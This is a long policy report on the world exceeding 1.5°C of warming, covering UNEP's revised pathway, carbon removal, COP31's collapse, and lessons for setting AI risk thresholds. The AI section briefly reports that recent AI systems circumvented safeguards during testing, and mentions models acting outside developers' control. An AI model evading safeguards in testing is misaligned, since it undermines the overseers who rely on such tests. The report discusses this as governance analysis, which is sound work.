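Scientists may not agree on when warming passed 1.5°C until well after it has happened. The Paris Agreement doesn't specify how to measure warming or who should announce that the world has exceeded a limit. In 2023, Richard Betts and colleagues suggested averaging the last ten years of observations with forecasts for the next ten, which would give an answer about a decade sooner than waiting for twenty years of data. In 2025, Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues used past temperature records and climate models to show that the first single year above a threshold usually falls within the first twenty-year period whose average reaches it. If 1.5°C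 follows the same pattern, that twenty-year period had begun by 2024, the first calendar year above 1.5°C.

### What the UN Environment Programme concluded

In 2025 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) still considered it technically possible to stay below 1.5°C, though it called the odds slim. It dropped that view in its Emissions Gap Report of 21 October 2026, the latest in a yearly series that compares governments' plans with the emissions cuts needed to meet the limits. The summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes exceeding 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C, the most that earlier scenarios had allowed, as "imminent and unavoidable".

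UNEP therefore replaced its benchmark with the path that had the smallest overshoot that still seemed feasible if every country began cutting emissions steeply in 2025. The table compares this path with UNEP's path for staying below 2°C and with the plans that governments have submitted. All cuts are in total greenhouse gas emissions, relative to 2025.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Cut by 2040 | Peak warming, with a 66% chance of staying within it |
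|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | 69% | 1.7–1.8°C |
| Below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% | 1.9°C |
| New national plans, if governments carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% | – | – |

On the lowest path, warming peaks around 2050 and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or less by 2100. UNEP considers this consistent with the Paris Agreement. Even if every government did what the path requires, there would be a one-in-three chance of a higher peak. Earlier benchmarks gave roughly even odds of staying below 1.5°C or exceeding it only slightly, while the new one gives similar odds of getting back to that level after about seventy years.

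The path would also require emissions to fall by an average of 5.7 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035. In 2025, the first of those years, global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes, almost the same as in 2024. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil carbon dioxide emissions to fall in 2026, but that decline would have to speed up and continue for years.

Changing the benchmark made governments appear closer to their goal. If they fully carried out their national plans, including those that depend on foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new path, compared with 25 billion above the previous year's path. Rogelj (2026), who helped write the report, warned that the gap had shrunk only because the benchmark had worsened. UNEP still projects warming far above the limit in 2100, at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.1°C if governments meet every pledge, including net-zero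 targets.

JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) similarly puts the lowest peak in the updated scenarios at around 1.7°C, with even odds, and finds that none of those scenarios limits warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it.

### How warming could be reversed

After net emissions reach zero, the temperature stays roughly level for centuries. To lower it, people must remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. They can plant forests, burn crops for energy and bury the carbon dioxide this releases, or use machines to filter the gas out of the air and store it underground.

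The amount follows from the figure behind the carbon budget, 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes:

removal needed for 0.1°C = 0.1 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes.

That is about five years of global emissions at the present rate, as IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* also states. The IPCC gives the same central figure, with a likely range of 160 to 370 billion tonnes. The calculation assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting a tonne warms it, which is reasonable for a small overshoot but less certain for a large one.

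UNEP's lowest path requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century. By this arithmetic, that would reverse only about 0.14°C of warming, although warming on this path peaks 0.2 to 0.3°C above the limit. Two things probably explain the difference. Warming has a 66% chance of staying below the stated peak, so the middle estimate is lower. Deep cuts in methane also cool the planet without any carbon removal, because methane breaks down in the air within about a decade.

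Removing 320 billion tonnes in the second half of the century would mean removing more than 6 billion tonnes a year. According to the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a regular assessment by an international group of researchers, people were removing about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it through forests. Newer methods accounted for about 1.3 million tonnes, roughly one five-thousandth of the annual removal the path would need. Forests also store carbon less securely, since fires, pests and drought can release it, and warming worsens all three.

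Cost is another obstacle. If removing and permanently storing a tonne of carbon dioxide eventually costs $100, far less than air-filtering machines cost to run today, reversing 0.1°C of warming would cost about $22 trillion. That is roughly a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. Most of the people who would pay are not yet born, and governments have not agreed how to divide the bill.

*Limiting Overshoot*, a separate UNEP report published in September, describes the path the agency wants as "overshoot, peak, and decline". According to Argus Media, the report found that even with optimistic growth, removal is unlikely to lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. Removal could therefore help bring warming back below 1.5°C by 2100 only if the peak stays well below 2°C.

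In "Overconfidence in climate overshoot" (*Nature*, 2024), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues warned that plans to return to 1.5°C may remove too little carbon dioxide. Most scenarios return to 1.5°C under a middle estimate of how strongly the climate responds to emissions. If it responds more strongly, warming will be higher when emissions reach net zero and might continue afterwards. The researchers calculated that guarding against this would require the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes more, and doubted that anyone could build it.

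Calling warming above 1.5°C an "overshoot" can obscure the uncertainty about whether temperatures will come back down. In a 2025 review of the idea, Andy Reisinger and colleagues distinguished exceeding 1.5°C from overshooting it, which also includes the return to that level. By that definition, nobody in 2026 can know whether the world is entering an overshoot or a permanent exceedance.

### What would not come back

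Some harm would ease if temperatures fell. Heatwaves and the worst downpours would become less frequent within years or decades. Schleussner and colleagues found that long-term risks would be lower if temperatures declined than if they only stopped rising. But they also found that the climate after an overshoot would differ from one that had never exceeded the limit, with some regions remaining warmer or drier than before.

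Sea level is the slowest to respond, and later cooling does not reverse its rise in time to help people on the coast. Schleussner and colleagues estimated that each century spent above 1.5°C would add around 40 centimetres to the sea level in 2300. That is a large share of the height of an atoll that stands 2 or 3 metres above the sea.

Ice sheets may have a point of no return, but a temporary overshoot might not push them past it. In 2023, Nils Bochow and colleagues simulated the Greenland ice sheet and found that it would eventually lose most of its ice if warming stayed above a threshold somewhere between 1.7 and 2.3°C. UNEP's lowest peak for warming already falls within that range. Because the ice melts slowly, the world could cross the threshold and still save most of the sheet by cooling again within a few centuries. This is a strong argument for returning to 1.5°C, even if it takes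 much longer than governments hope.

In 2024, Tessa Möller and colleagues studied four large systems: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic Ocean circulation and the Amazon rainforest. They estimated a 45% chance (range 23–71%) that at least one would tip by 2300 if governments followed their current policies until 2100, even if temperatures later fell back below 1.5°C. Each additional tenth of a degree of overshoot raised the risk, which rose much faster once peak warming exceeded 2°C.

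Returning to 1.5°C after an overshoot would not bring back species that had died out or people killed by heat or floods. Coral reefs might regrow if corals survived somewhere nearby, but only over many decades. Debra Roberts, a co-author of UNEP's September report, said that countries' ambition will determine "whether overshoot lasts for decades or lasts for millennia".

### Keep, change or drop the limit

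UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, wants to keep 1.5°C as a level to return to. She told journalists that the "1.5C target is still the goal" but that governments now need to approach it "from above" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Climate Analytics, a research group that has long advised the small islands, agrees. Its *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7°C, then falls below 1.5°C, ideally well below it. The path relies on a rapid end to fossil fuel use and deep cuts in methane.

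The case for this position is that scientists judged warming above 1.5°C dangerous before it happened, and emitting too much has not made it safer. Having a level to return to also gives governments a reason to cut emissions after net zero.

A promise to return to 1.5°C by 2100 is easy to make because no minister now in office will have to keep it, and the prospect of removing carbon dioxide later may make emitting it now seem less serious. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) raises a related concern, that UNEP's September report paid too little attention to ending fossil fuels. A return goal would be harder to misuse if governments also agreed on a limit on peak warming and on how much removal each country must pay for, but none of them has offered to negotiate either.

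A second option is to use 2°C as the working limit. Its carbon budget would last about twenty-five years at present emissions, so governments could plan for it without relying on large-scale carbon removal. The treaty's wording also gives 2°C firmer status than 1.5°C. The main objection is that people on atolls and reefs would bear the harm from the extra warming. Also, if removal can bring warming back below 1.5°C only from a peak well below 2°C, a government that plans for 2°C is probably giving up on returning below 1.5°C. Even the 2°C limit would require larger emissions cuts than governments have planned. UNEP's path to it requires a 24 per cent cut by 2035, well beyond the 11–15 per cent in the national plans.

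Others want to stop organizing policy around temperature. Shortly before COP30, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a large investor in clean energy, argued that temperature was not the best measure of progress and that governments should judge climate policy by how much it improves lives, especially in poor countries. Gates is right that a poor family may gain more from a vaccine or better seeds than from a slightly cooler planet. But if governments dropped the limits altogether, they would have no agreed basis for deciding when net emissions must reach zero or how much carbon dioxide to remove afterwards.

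Solar geoengineering would lower the temperature without removing any greenhouse gas. In the most studied method, aircraft would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back to space. Particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world this way by about half a degree for a year or two. Supporters see the method as a way to lower the peak temperature of an overshoot while slower greenhouse gas removal takes effect.

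The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so people would have to keep spraying for as long as the excess carbon dioxide remained. On UNEP's lowest path, that could mean half a century. If a war or political dispute stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would return within about a decade, much faster than ecosystems or farmers could adjust. Spraying would not reduce ocean acidity, and it could shift rainfall in ways that harm some countries. Governments would also have to choose a target temperature, and they have failed to agree even on whether to "welcome" a scientific report.

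In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders chaired by Pascal Lamy, recommended a moratorium on large-scale use of solar geoengineering alongside more research. In 2024 the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up an expert group to study it. UNEP advised in September that cutting emissions remains the first priority.

### Does the duty survive the breach?

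Whether 1.5°C is a one-time target or a standing duty matters to the small islands. If it were a one-time target, states could say that their duty to pursue it ended when the world missed it, whereas under a standing duty every year above the limit adds to what they owe.

The law mostly supports the islands. The treaty asks states to pursue efforts, and a state can keep doing so after its first efforts fall short. Under the general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state that breaches an obligation must still perform it. The law of treaties also prevents a state from using impossibility as a reason to get out of a treaty if its own breach made the treaty impossible to carry out.

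The islands can also rely on a legal duty on states that does not depend on any temperature limit. In 2024 a group of island states obtained an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that greenhouse gases pollute the oceans and that states must take all necessary measures to control them. The tribunal added that complying with the Paris Agreement would not by itself be enough. A year later, the International Court of Justice found a similar general duty to prevent harm.

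This argument is limited because the world's failure to meet Article 2's collective aim does not prove that any particular state broke the law. The treaty also never mentions returning to 1.5°C after passing it. A lawyer can argue that limiting warming to 1.5°C includes bringing it back to that level, but governments could settle the point by agreeing on it at a COP.

### How the Antalya Pact collapsed

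Türkiye presided over COP31 in November 2026, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. The two countries' teams proposed a cover decision, the main political text of a conference, and consulted the parties about it on 10 and 11 November. *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (COP31 Presidency, 2026) lists the opinions from those meetings without naming the states that held them. Some parties thought that 1.5°C "remains right goal" and that the world could still return to it. Others wanted no top-down targets and no text aimed at particular energy sources. There were also calls to continue the move away from fossil fuels.

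The COP31 Presidency issued the first draft to take up these views, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), on 16 November and a revised version three days later. The two versions' paragraphs on overshoot and on who should act compare as follows.

| Subject | Draft of 16 November | Draft of 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length of overshoot | Limit both | Limit both |
| Return to below 1.5°C | "As early as possible within this century" | No pledge in the paragraphs on overshoot |
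| National plans | Strive to exceed targets; revisit and strengthen plans before the next global stocktake | Strive to exceed targets |
| Rich countries | Take the lead, including a call for net zero by 2030 and net removal by 2040 | Take the lead, with no dates |
| Emissions that used up the 1.5°C budget | About four-fifths, all attributed to rich countries | At least four-fifths, attributed to past emissions in general |
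| Next step | A yearly ministerial meeting on what rich countries failed to do before 2020 | A high-level discussion of overshoot science in 2027 |

The revised draft left out the pledge to return to 1.5°C, which the islands needed most, and the dates for rich countries, which many developing states wanted. The pledge would have strengthened the legal argument that the duty continues after the limit is passed. It would also have implied that somebody must pay to remove hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Either effect could explain why the pledge was hard to keep in the text.

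The IPCC had calculated that the whole world's emissions up to 2019 used about four-fifths of the total carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The first draft wrongly attributed all of that to rich countries, and one of the changes corrected this. The four-fifths figure was also out of date. By the latest estimates, the world has used about 95 per cent of the budget.

Carbon Brief and the Third World Network broadly agree on how the conference ended but disagree about who was to blame. According to Carbon Brief, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final text in the last hours. The text contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or to increasing climate finance from rich countries to poorer ones. Many developing countries also complained that the conference had not decided on a proposed $120 billion target for climate adaptation.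 Panama also rejected the text, arguing that it was an inadequate response to the crisis, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026).

Chatterjee and Kung give the other side's account, relying largely on unnamed sources. They write that the presidency published no new texts between 19 November and the early hours of 22 November, which made many developing countries suspect that it was consulting only the rich ones. On the evening of 21 November, the EU and some island and least developed states told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without a roadmap for the transition away from fossil fuels. Brazil had started the roadmap as a voluntary initiative when it presided over COP30. The EU reportedly claimed the support of 130 countries. But the African and Arab groups, some of the islands and the Like-minded Developing Countries,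 a bloc that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, did not support the roadmap. Their negotiators answered that a formal decision should contain only what everyone accepted.

After the final texts appeared, a last huddle failed to settle the dispute. Many developing countries said in the closing session that they would have adopted the pact despite its weak finance terms, so fossil fuels were the immediate cause of the collapse. Finance still mattered, because the EU was asking for a concession on fossil fuels while offering developing countries little of what they wanted in return.

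The EU's insistence was also easy to attack. It told the closing session that it could not endorse a decision that "does not even mention fossil fuels". *Six days to home from COP31*, by Gharde and Larkin (2026) of the University of Manchester, points out that in August 2025 the EU had announced that it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy, including oil and liquefied natural gas. The paper calls the story of an EU stand against fossil fuels highly misleading. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not make the EU wrong about the text. Burning fossil fuels causes most of the warming that the pact was supposed to limit, and UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires burning far less.

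Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026) asked whether no deal was better than a bad one. The environmental group NRDC's assessment, *As Climate Overshoot Looms, Did COP31 Deliver Progress on Climate Action* (Guy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), was more critical, saying that the conference had "failed to meet the moment on several fronts". The paragraphs on overshoot and the planned discussion in 2027 were lost with the rest of the pact, although almost no party had publicly objected to limiting the size and length of the overshoot.

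## What carries over to agreeing a tolerable level of AI risk?

Days after the talks in Antalya collapsed, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for the risks of artificial intelligence within a year. He made the call at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Much of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such models could help criminals attack power grids, help terrorists make a biological weapon, or act outside their developers' control. As with climate change, governments would have to decide how much risk to accept before anyone can measure it well.

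### What states and companies have agreed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the promise and notes that it left companies free to define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or by other factors. Much like "dangerous" in the 1992 climate convention, "intolerable" implies that some risk is tolerable but leaves the amount open.

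*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the number of states that signed a parallel statement in Seoul. The table lists it beside the main statements of autumn 2026.

| Statement | Supporters | What it contains on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments and ministerial statement, May 2024 | 16 companies; 27 states and the EU | Companies set their own thresholds; states intend to identify thresholds for severe risk |
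| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | States would explore an institution that convenes them "when capability thresholds are crossed" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | A common framework for evaluating models, shutdown mechanisms and alerts |
| Guterres's proposal, November 2026 | None yet | Shared safety measures, common testing and independent oversight |

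None of them contains a shared numerical limit. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Norway and Finland launched together, does not specify the capability thresholds it refers to. The Paris Call, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to build ways of shutting down models within their control. Developers also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the judgement to them. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, and the text does lack deadlines and penalties. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

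In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Guterres's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the proposed framework is not a treaty or regulation but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in the United States, President Trump brought together a group of executives in September, and they signed an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation.

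### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm. A regulator might rule that no model may raise the yearly chance of a biological weapons attack by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as guiding an untrained person through making a weapon. If a model crosses it, the developer must add safeguards before going further.

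Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they describe the harm that people want to avoid. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an expensive model, that the risk is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a number has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

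Invented numbers show how one leads to the other. Suppose that 200 groups want to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year without AI. Together they have about a 0.2 per cent chance. The risk that a model adds is then

added risk = 0.2% × (m − 1) × s,

where m is the factor by which the model multiplies a group's chances and s is the share of groups that get past the developer's safeguards. If the risk threshold allows AI to add 0.1 percentage points and there are no safeguards, m can be at most 1.5. If the safeguards stop nine groups in ten, m can be as high as 6. The developer then has to find the test result that corresponds to that value of m, which becomes the capability threshold.

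The result depends heavily on the guessed number of groups. With 2,000 groups and no safeguards, the highest permitted m falls to 1.05, and with 20 groups it rises to 6. Nobody knows the real number to within a factor of ten, and tests measure m only indirectly. By comparison, the likely range for the equivalent figure in climate science, the warming from each tonne of carbon dioxide, spans a little over a factor of two.

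Schuett, who also worked on the 2024 paper, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Most of the experts agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to check them, and that companies should disclose when a model crosses one. They also expected conflicts of interest to lead companies to underestimate risks. A threshold does more than warn only if a company must act when it is crossed, but the experts did not agree on what companies should do beyond disclosure.

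The survey probably overstates support for thresholds. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions were worded on the assumption that thresholds were worth having, and some participants questioned this in their comments. The survey also separated capability thresholds, which depend on whether safeguards are adequate, from red lines, capabilities that people would find unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

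Companies have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and have mostly described them in words rather than numbers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the safety frameworks of eight companies as of late 2025. Under Meta's three levels, it would release a model that gave no significant help towards a catastrophe, hold back one that gave significant help, and stop developing one that could uniquely make a catastrophic scenario possible. xAI set numbers, but for behaviour in tests. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. The institute found that xAI had not tied these numbers to any particular way of causing harm. It found no public framework from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

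### What writers who compare the two fields conclude

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI and the climate crisis among three existential threats. Several writers have looked for more specific lessons.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, warns that the climate movement "built a cliff that wasn't there". The temperature limits helped people hold governments to account, but many came to see 1.5°C as a point beyond which all was lost. When the average temperature in 2024 passed it, campaigners had to explain hastily that this wasn't so. The essay sees a similar habit in arguments over when AI will match human abilities in general, which treat the technology as if it would turn from safe to dangerous overnight. It recommends preparing in ways that would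 help whichever forecast proves right.

This is only one campaigner's recollection of how the public reacted, but the warning applies to capability thresholds too. A developer whose model scores just below a threshold may treat the model as safe, as governments once treated warming of 1.9°C. The 2015 expert review replaced the idea of a guardrail with that of a defence line to hold as low as possible, and AI thresholds should be understood the same way. Britain's nuclear regulator already works this way. By its standards, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until further cuts would cost far more than they are worth.

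The essay also says that campaigners were wrong to treat adaptation to warming as giving up. It quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI who argue that it gets harder to control which AI systems people build as the number of developers grows, so societies must also prepare to cope with the harm. Climate policy supports this advice, since governments were still disputing money for adaptation at COP31, more than thirty years after the climate convention.

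In *After Paris*, the policy analyst Jared Perlo (2025) points out that governments began the climate talks years before scientists had reached a strong consensus, and argues that they should do the same for AI. He is right that states can commit themselves under uncertainty. But the first climate commitments were weak partly because states disagreed about costs, and waiting for better science would not have settled that. Perlo wanted work on a binding AI agreement to begin at the next AI summit after February 2025, but the statements of autumn 2026 are all voluntary.

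Writers disagree about whether climate change or AI is the harder problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately. The climate campaigner contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter. The campaigner's description is more accurate for the most capable models, and having so few parties makes agreement easier. The paper's description fits better for capabilities that are a few years old, which many developers can reproduce. Limits on frontier AI are therefore easier to enforce early, while few companies can reach them.

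### A shared promise and something to measure

The climate convention gave nearly every state the same objective to interpret and a yearly conference at which to interpret it. AI has a weaker equivalent in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed in 2023. It recognized an urgent need to manage the risks together but created no legal objective. The Norwegian and Finnish call contains a better candidate for a shared objective, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Guterres's framework could adopt a sentence like this, which would be vague enough for rivals to sign and would give later negotiators something to make precise.

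A common measure is much harder to find for AI than for climate. Climate policy can follow a chain from emissions to concentrations to temperature to damage, and scientists know the links well enough to calculate a carbon budget. The nearest AI equivalent runs from training compute, the computing power used to train a model, to the model's capabilities to the risk of harm. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and puts stricter duties on its provider. But Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, though useful as a first filter. Most of the surveyed experts agreed that it alone should not determine whether a model is too dangerous.

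AI has no equivalent of the 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, because better training methods give more capability for the same computing power. There is also no common unit for the harms from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that "meaningful uplift", the phrase developers use for help with biological weapons, is too vague to enforce consistently. According to the Norwegian and Finnish call, recent AI systems have circumvented safeguards during testing, a problem that temperature records, despite their many flaws, do not have.

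Instead of agreeing on a single number, governments could set a separate threshold for each kind of harm and use the same tests in every country. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would be a start. A set of thresholds would be less memorable than 1.5°C and harder for campaigners to turn into a slogan.

### Panel, review and exposed states

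The scientific panel is the feature of climate policy with the closest AI equivalent. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report in July 2026 and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Like the IPCC, the panel supplies evidence and governments decide. But the IPCC can rely on published research, while much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it. Anthropic has shared its detailed list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organizations, and Meta withholds parts of its threat scenarios. There are sound security reasons for this secrecy, but a panel would still need the right to see the material in confidence. It also could not take six or seven years over each assessment, as the IPCC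 does.

No intergovernmental body is required to reconsider an AI threshold on a set date. Companies often revise their frameworks, but they choose when to do so and whether to loosen or tighten them. An AI agreement could copy the Cancún review clause, which set a date and provided only for making the goal stricter. It could also require a review after certain events, such as a serious incident or the first model to cross a threshold, roughly as the Norwegian and Finnish call proposes. Calendar reviews alone suit AI less well than climate, because AI changes within months while the climate warms by a quarter of a degree per decade.

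The small island states could press for 1.5°C because they had seats in a body that decides by consensus. Most states are exposed to AI but have no say over its development. Of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, 111 had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Gill cited a count showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

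Barbados, a member of the islands' climate alliance, co-hosted the Bridgetown summit. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the power to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them. That would protect Barbados from a faulty product but not from an attack by someone using the same model abroad. A group of buyers could ask for more, including test results in their own languages and a part in setting the thresholds. American safety rules offer a precedent for extra protection, requiring oil and gas facilities to meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

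### Pledges without a total

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, much as states write their own climate plans under the Paris Agreement, and in both cases outsiders have little power to reject the content. Analysts can add the climate plans together and compare the total with an emissions path, but they cannot do this with the companies' thresholds, because the companies use different words and different tests.

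*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and argues that regulators should set it through democratic processes. In early 2025 it found that no developer had explicitly set one. The risks from separate developers add up. If ten developers each accepted a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the world would face a chance of nearly 10 per cent per year. Holding the total to 1 per cent would leave the developers an average of about 0.1 per cent each. Companies and their governments would then argue over the shares, as states have argued over emissions.

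The EU's code of practice comes closest to an outside check. Companies that sign it commit to setting measurable thresholds for how much of each systemic risk is acceptable, justifying them and leaving a margin for error. Regulators could then add up the companies' risk estimates and publish the total, even if it is rough. The UN Environment Programme's yearly emissions gap reports do this for climate plans, and they have embarrassed governments even though the programme can't compel them to act.

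### Breach and time

The world may still be able to bring warming down after passing 1.5°C. Whether a breach of an AI risk limit can be reversed depends largely on who holds the model. A company that runs a dangerous model on its own computers can switch it off if it still has control, and signatories of the Paris Call have promised to be able to do so. If a developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and no one can recall them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls such irreversible steps "one-way doors".

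The idea of overshoot therefore applies poorly to AI. Planning to exceed a threshold and return later makes sense only if the developer can certainly withdraw the model, and even then the harm already done would remain. Where return can't be guaranteed, the best alternative is a safety margin before the threshold, with testing before release and, for the most worrying capabilities, during training.

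Governments took 18 years to get from the 1992 convention to the 2°C goal at Cancún, and another five to reach the Paris Agreement. Guterres has asked for an AI framework within one year. Attention to AI has grown faster than attention to climate change did. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But no one planned to negotiate an outcome at Bridgetown, and attention to climate change also grew much faster than emissions cuts did.

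Perlo suggests drafting agreements now, so that governments have a text ready when a severe risk becomes concrete. Other industries often got their safety rules after disasters. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the example of American dams, for which Congress passed a safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. The climate campaigner doubts that a crisis is enough, since hurricanes and floods have not produced climate policy on a matching scale. Perlo and the campaigner can both be right, because a disaster gives proposals a chance for only a short time, so they need to be written beforehand.

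### Are aviation, nuclear safety or the ozone treaty better models?

Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In all four, public agencies commonly decide which risks are acceptable, companies must prove that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check that they do. AI companies do most of this themselves. Guterres made a similar comparison when he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

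The case for this licensing model is strong. The main risks of frontier AI may come from a small number of decisions by a few companies, so regulating them would be more like licensing a reactor than limiting the emissions of billions of people. A national regulator could refuse a licence without waiting for almost 200 states to agree. Aviation authorities also have a usable numerical limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

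The usual reply is that AI is too new and too general for such numbers. Experts made this point at a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit, according to an OECD blog post also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Others there answered that nuclear power was new too when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That answer is only partly convincing, because engineers could estimate the risk of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and no one has a comparable breakdown of how a general-purpose model might cause a disaster. AI's newness is a good reason to distrust a precise number, but it doesn't justify doing without licences and inspections.

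States also choose their own limits on nuclear risk, and many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards are not binding. The French limit on the risk of damage to a reactor's core, for example, is ten times stricter than the American one. States can tolerate such differences partly because the people nearest a reactor usually bear most of the danger. But an AI model from the country with the loosest rules can reach users everywhere. National licensing of AI would therefore need an internationally agreed minimum standard, and negotiating one would raise many of the problems that the climate talks have faced.

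The ozone treaty did bind states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and money and technology for poorer countries. AI lacks the first two, because experts still disagree about how likely the worst harms are and no harmless substitute exists for a capability that can be used to design both drugs and new pathogens. Help for poorer countries is easier to copy, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to build their AI capacity.

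The treaty's trade restrictions may be its most useful part. Governments trying to limit AI cannot rely on fear of a disaster to make states cooperate, because nobody knows which capability would cause one, and cooperation collapsed in the climate experiments when players did not know where the threshold lay. Trade restrictions would work without that knowledge. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can enter markets. If enough large economies did this together, even a developer whose government had refused to sign would have a reason to comply. The United States and China could still retaliate, and their home markets are large enough to sustain their companies. A market rule would also not cover models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.
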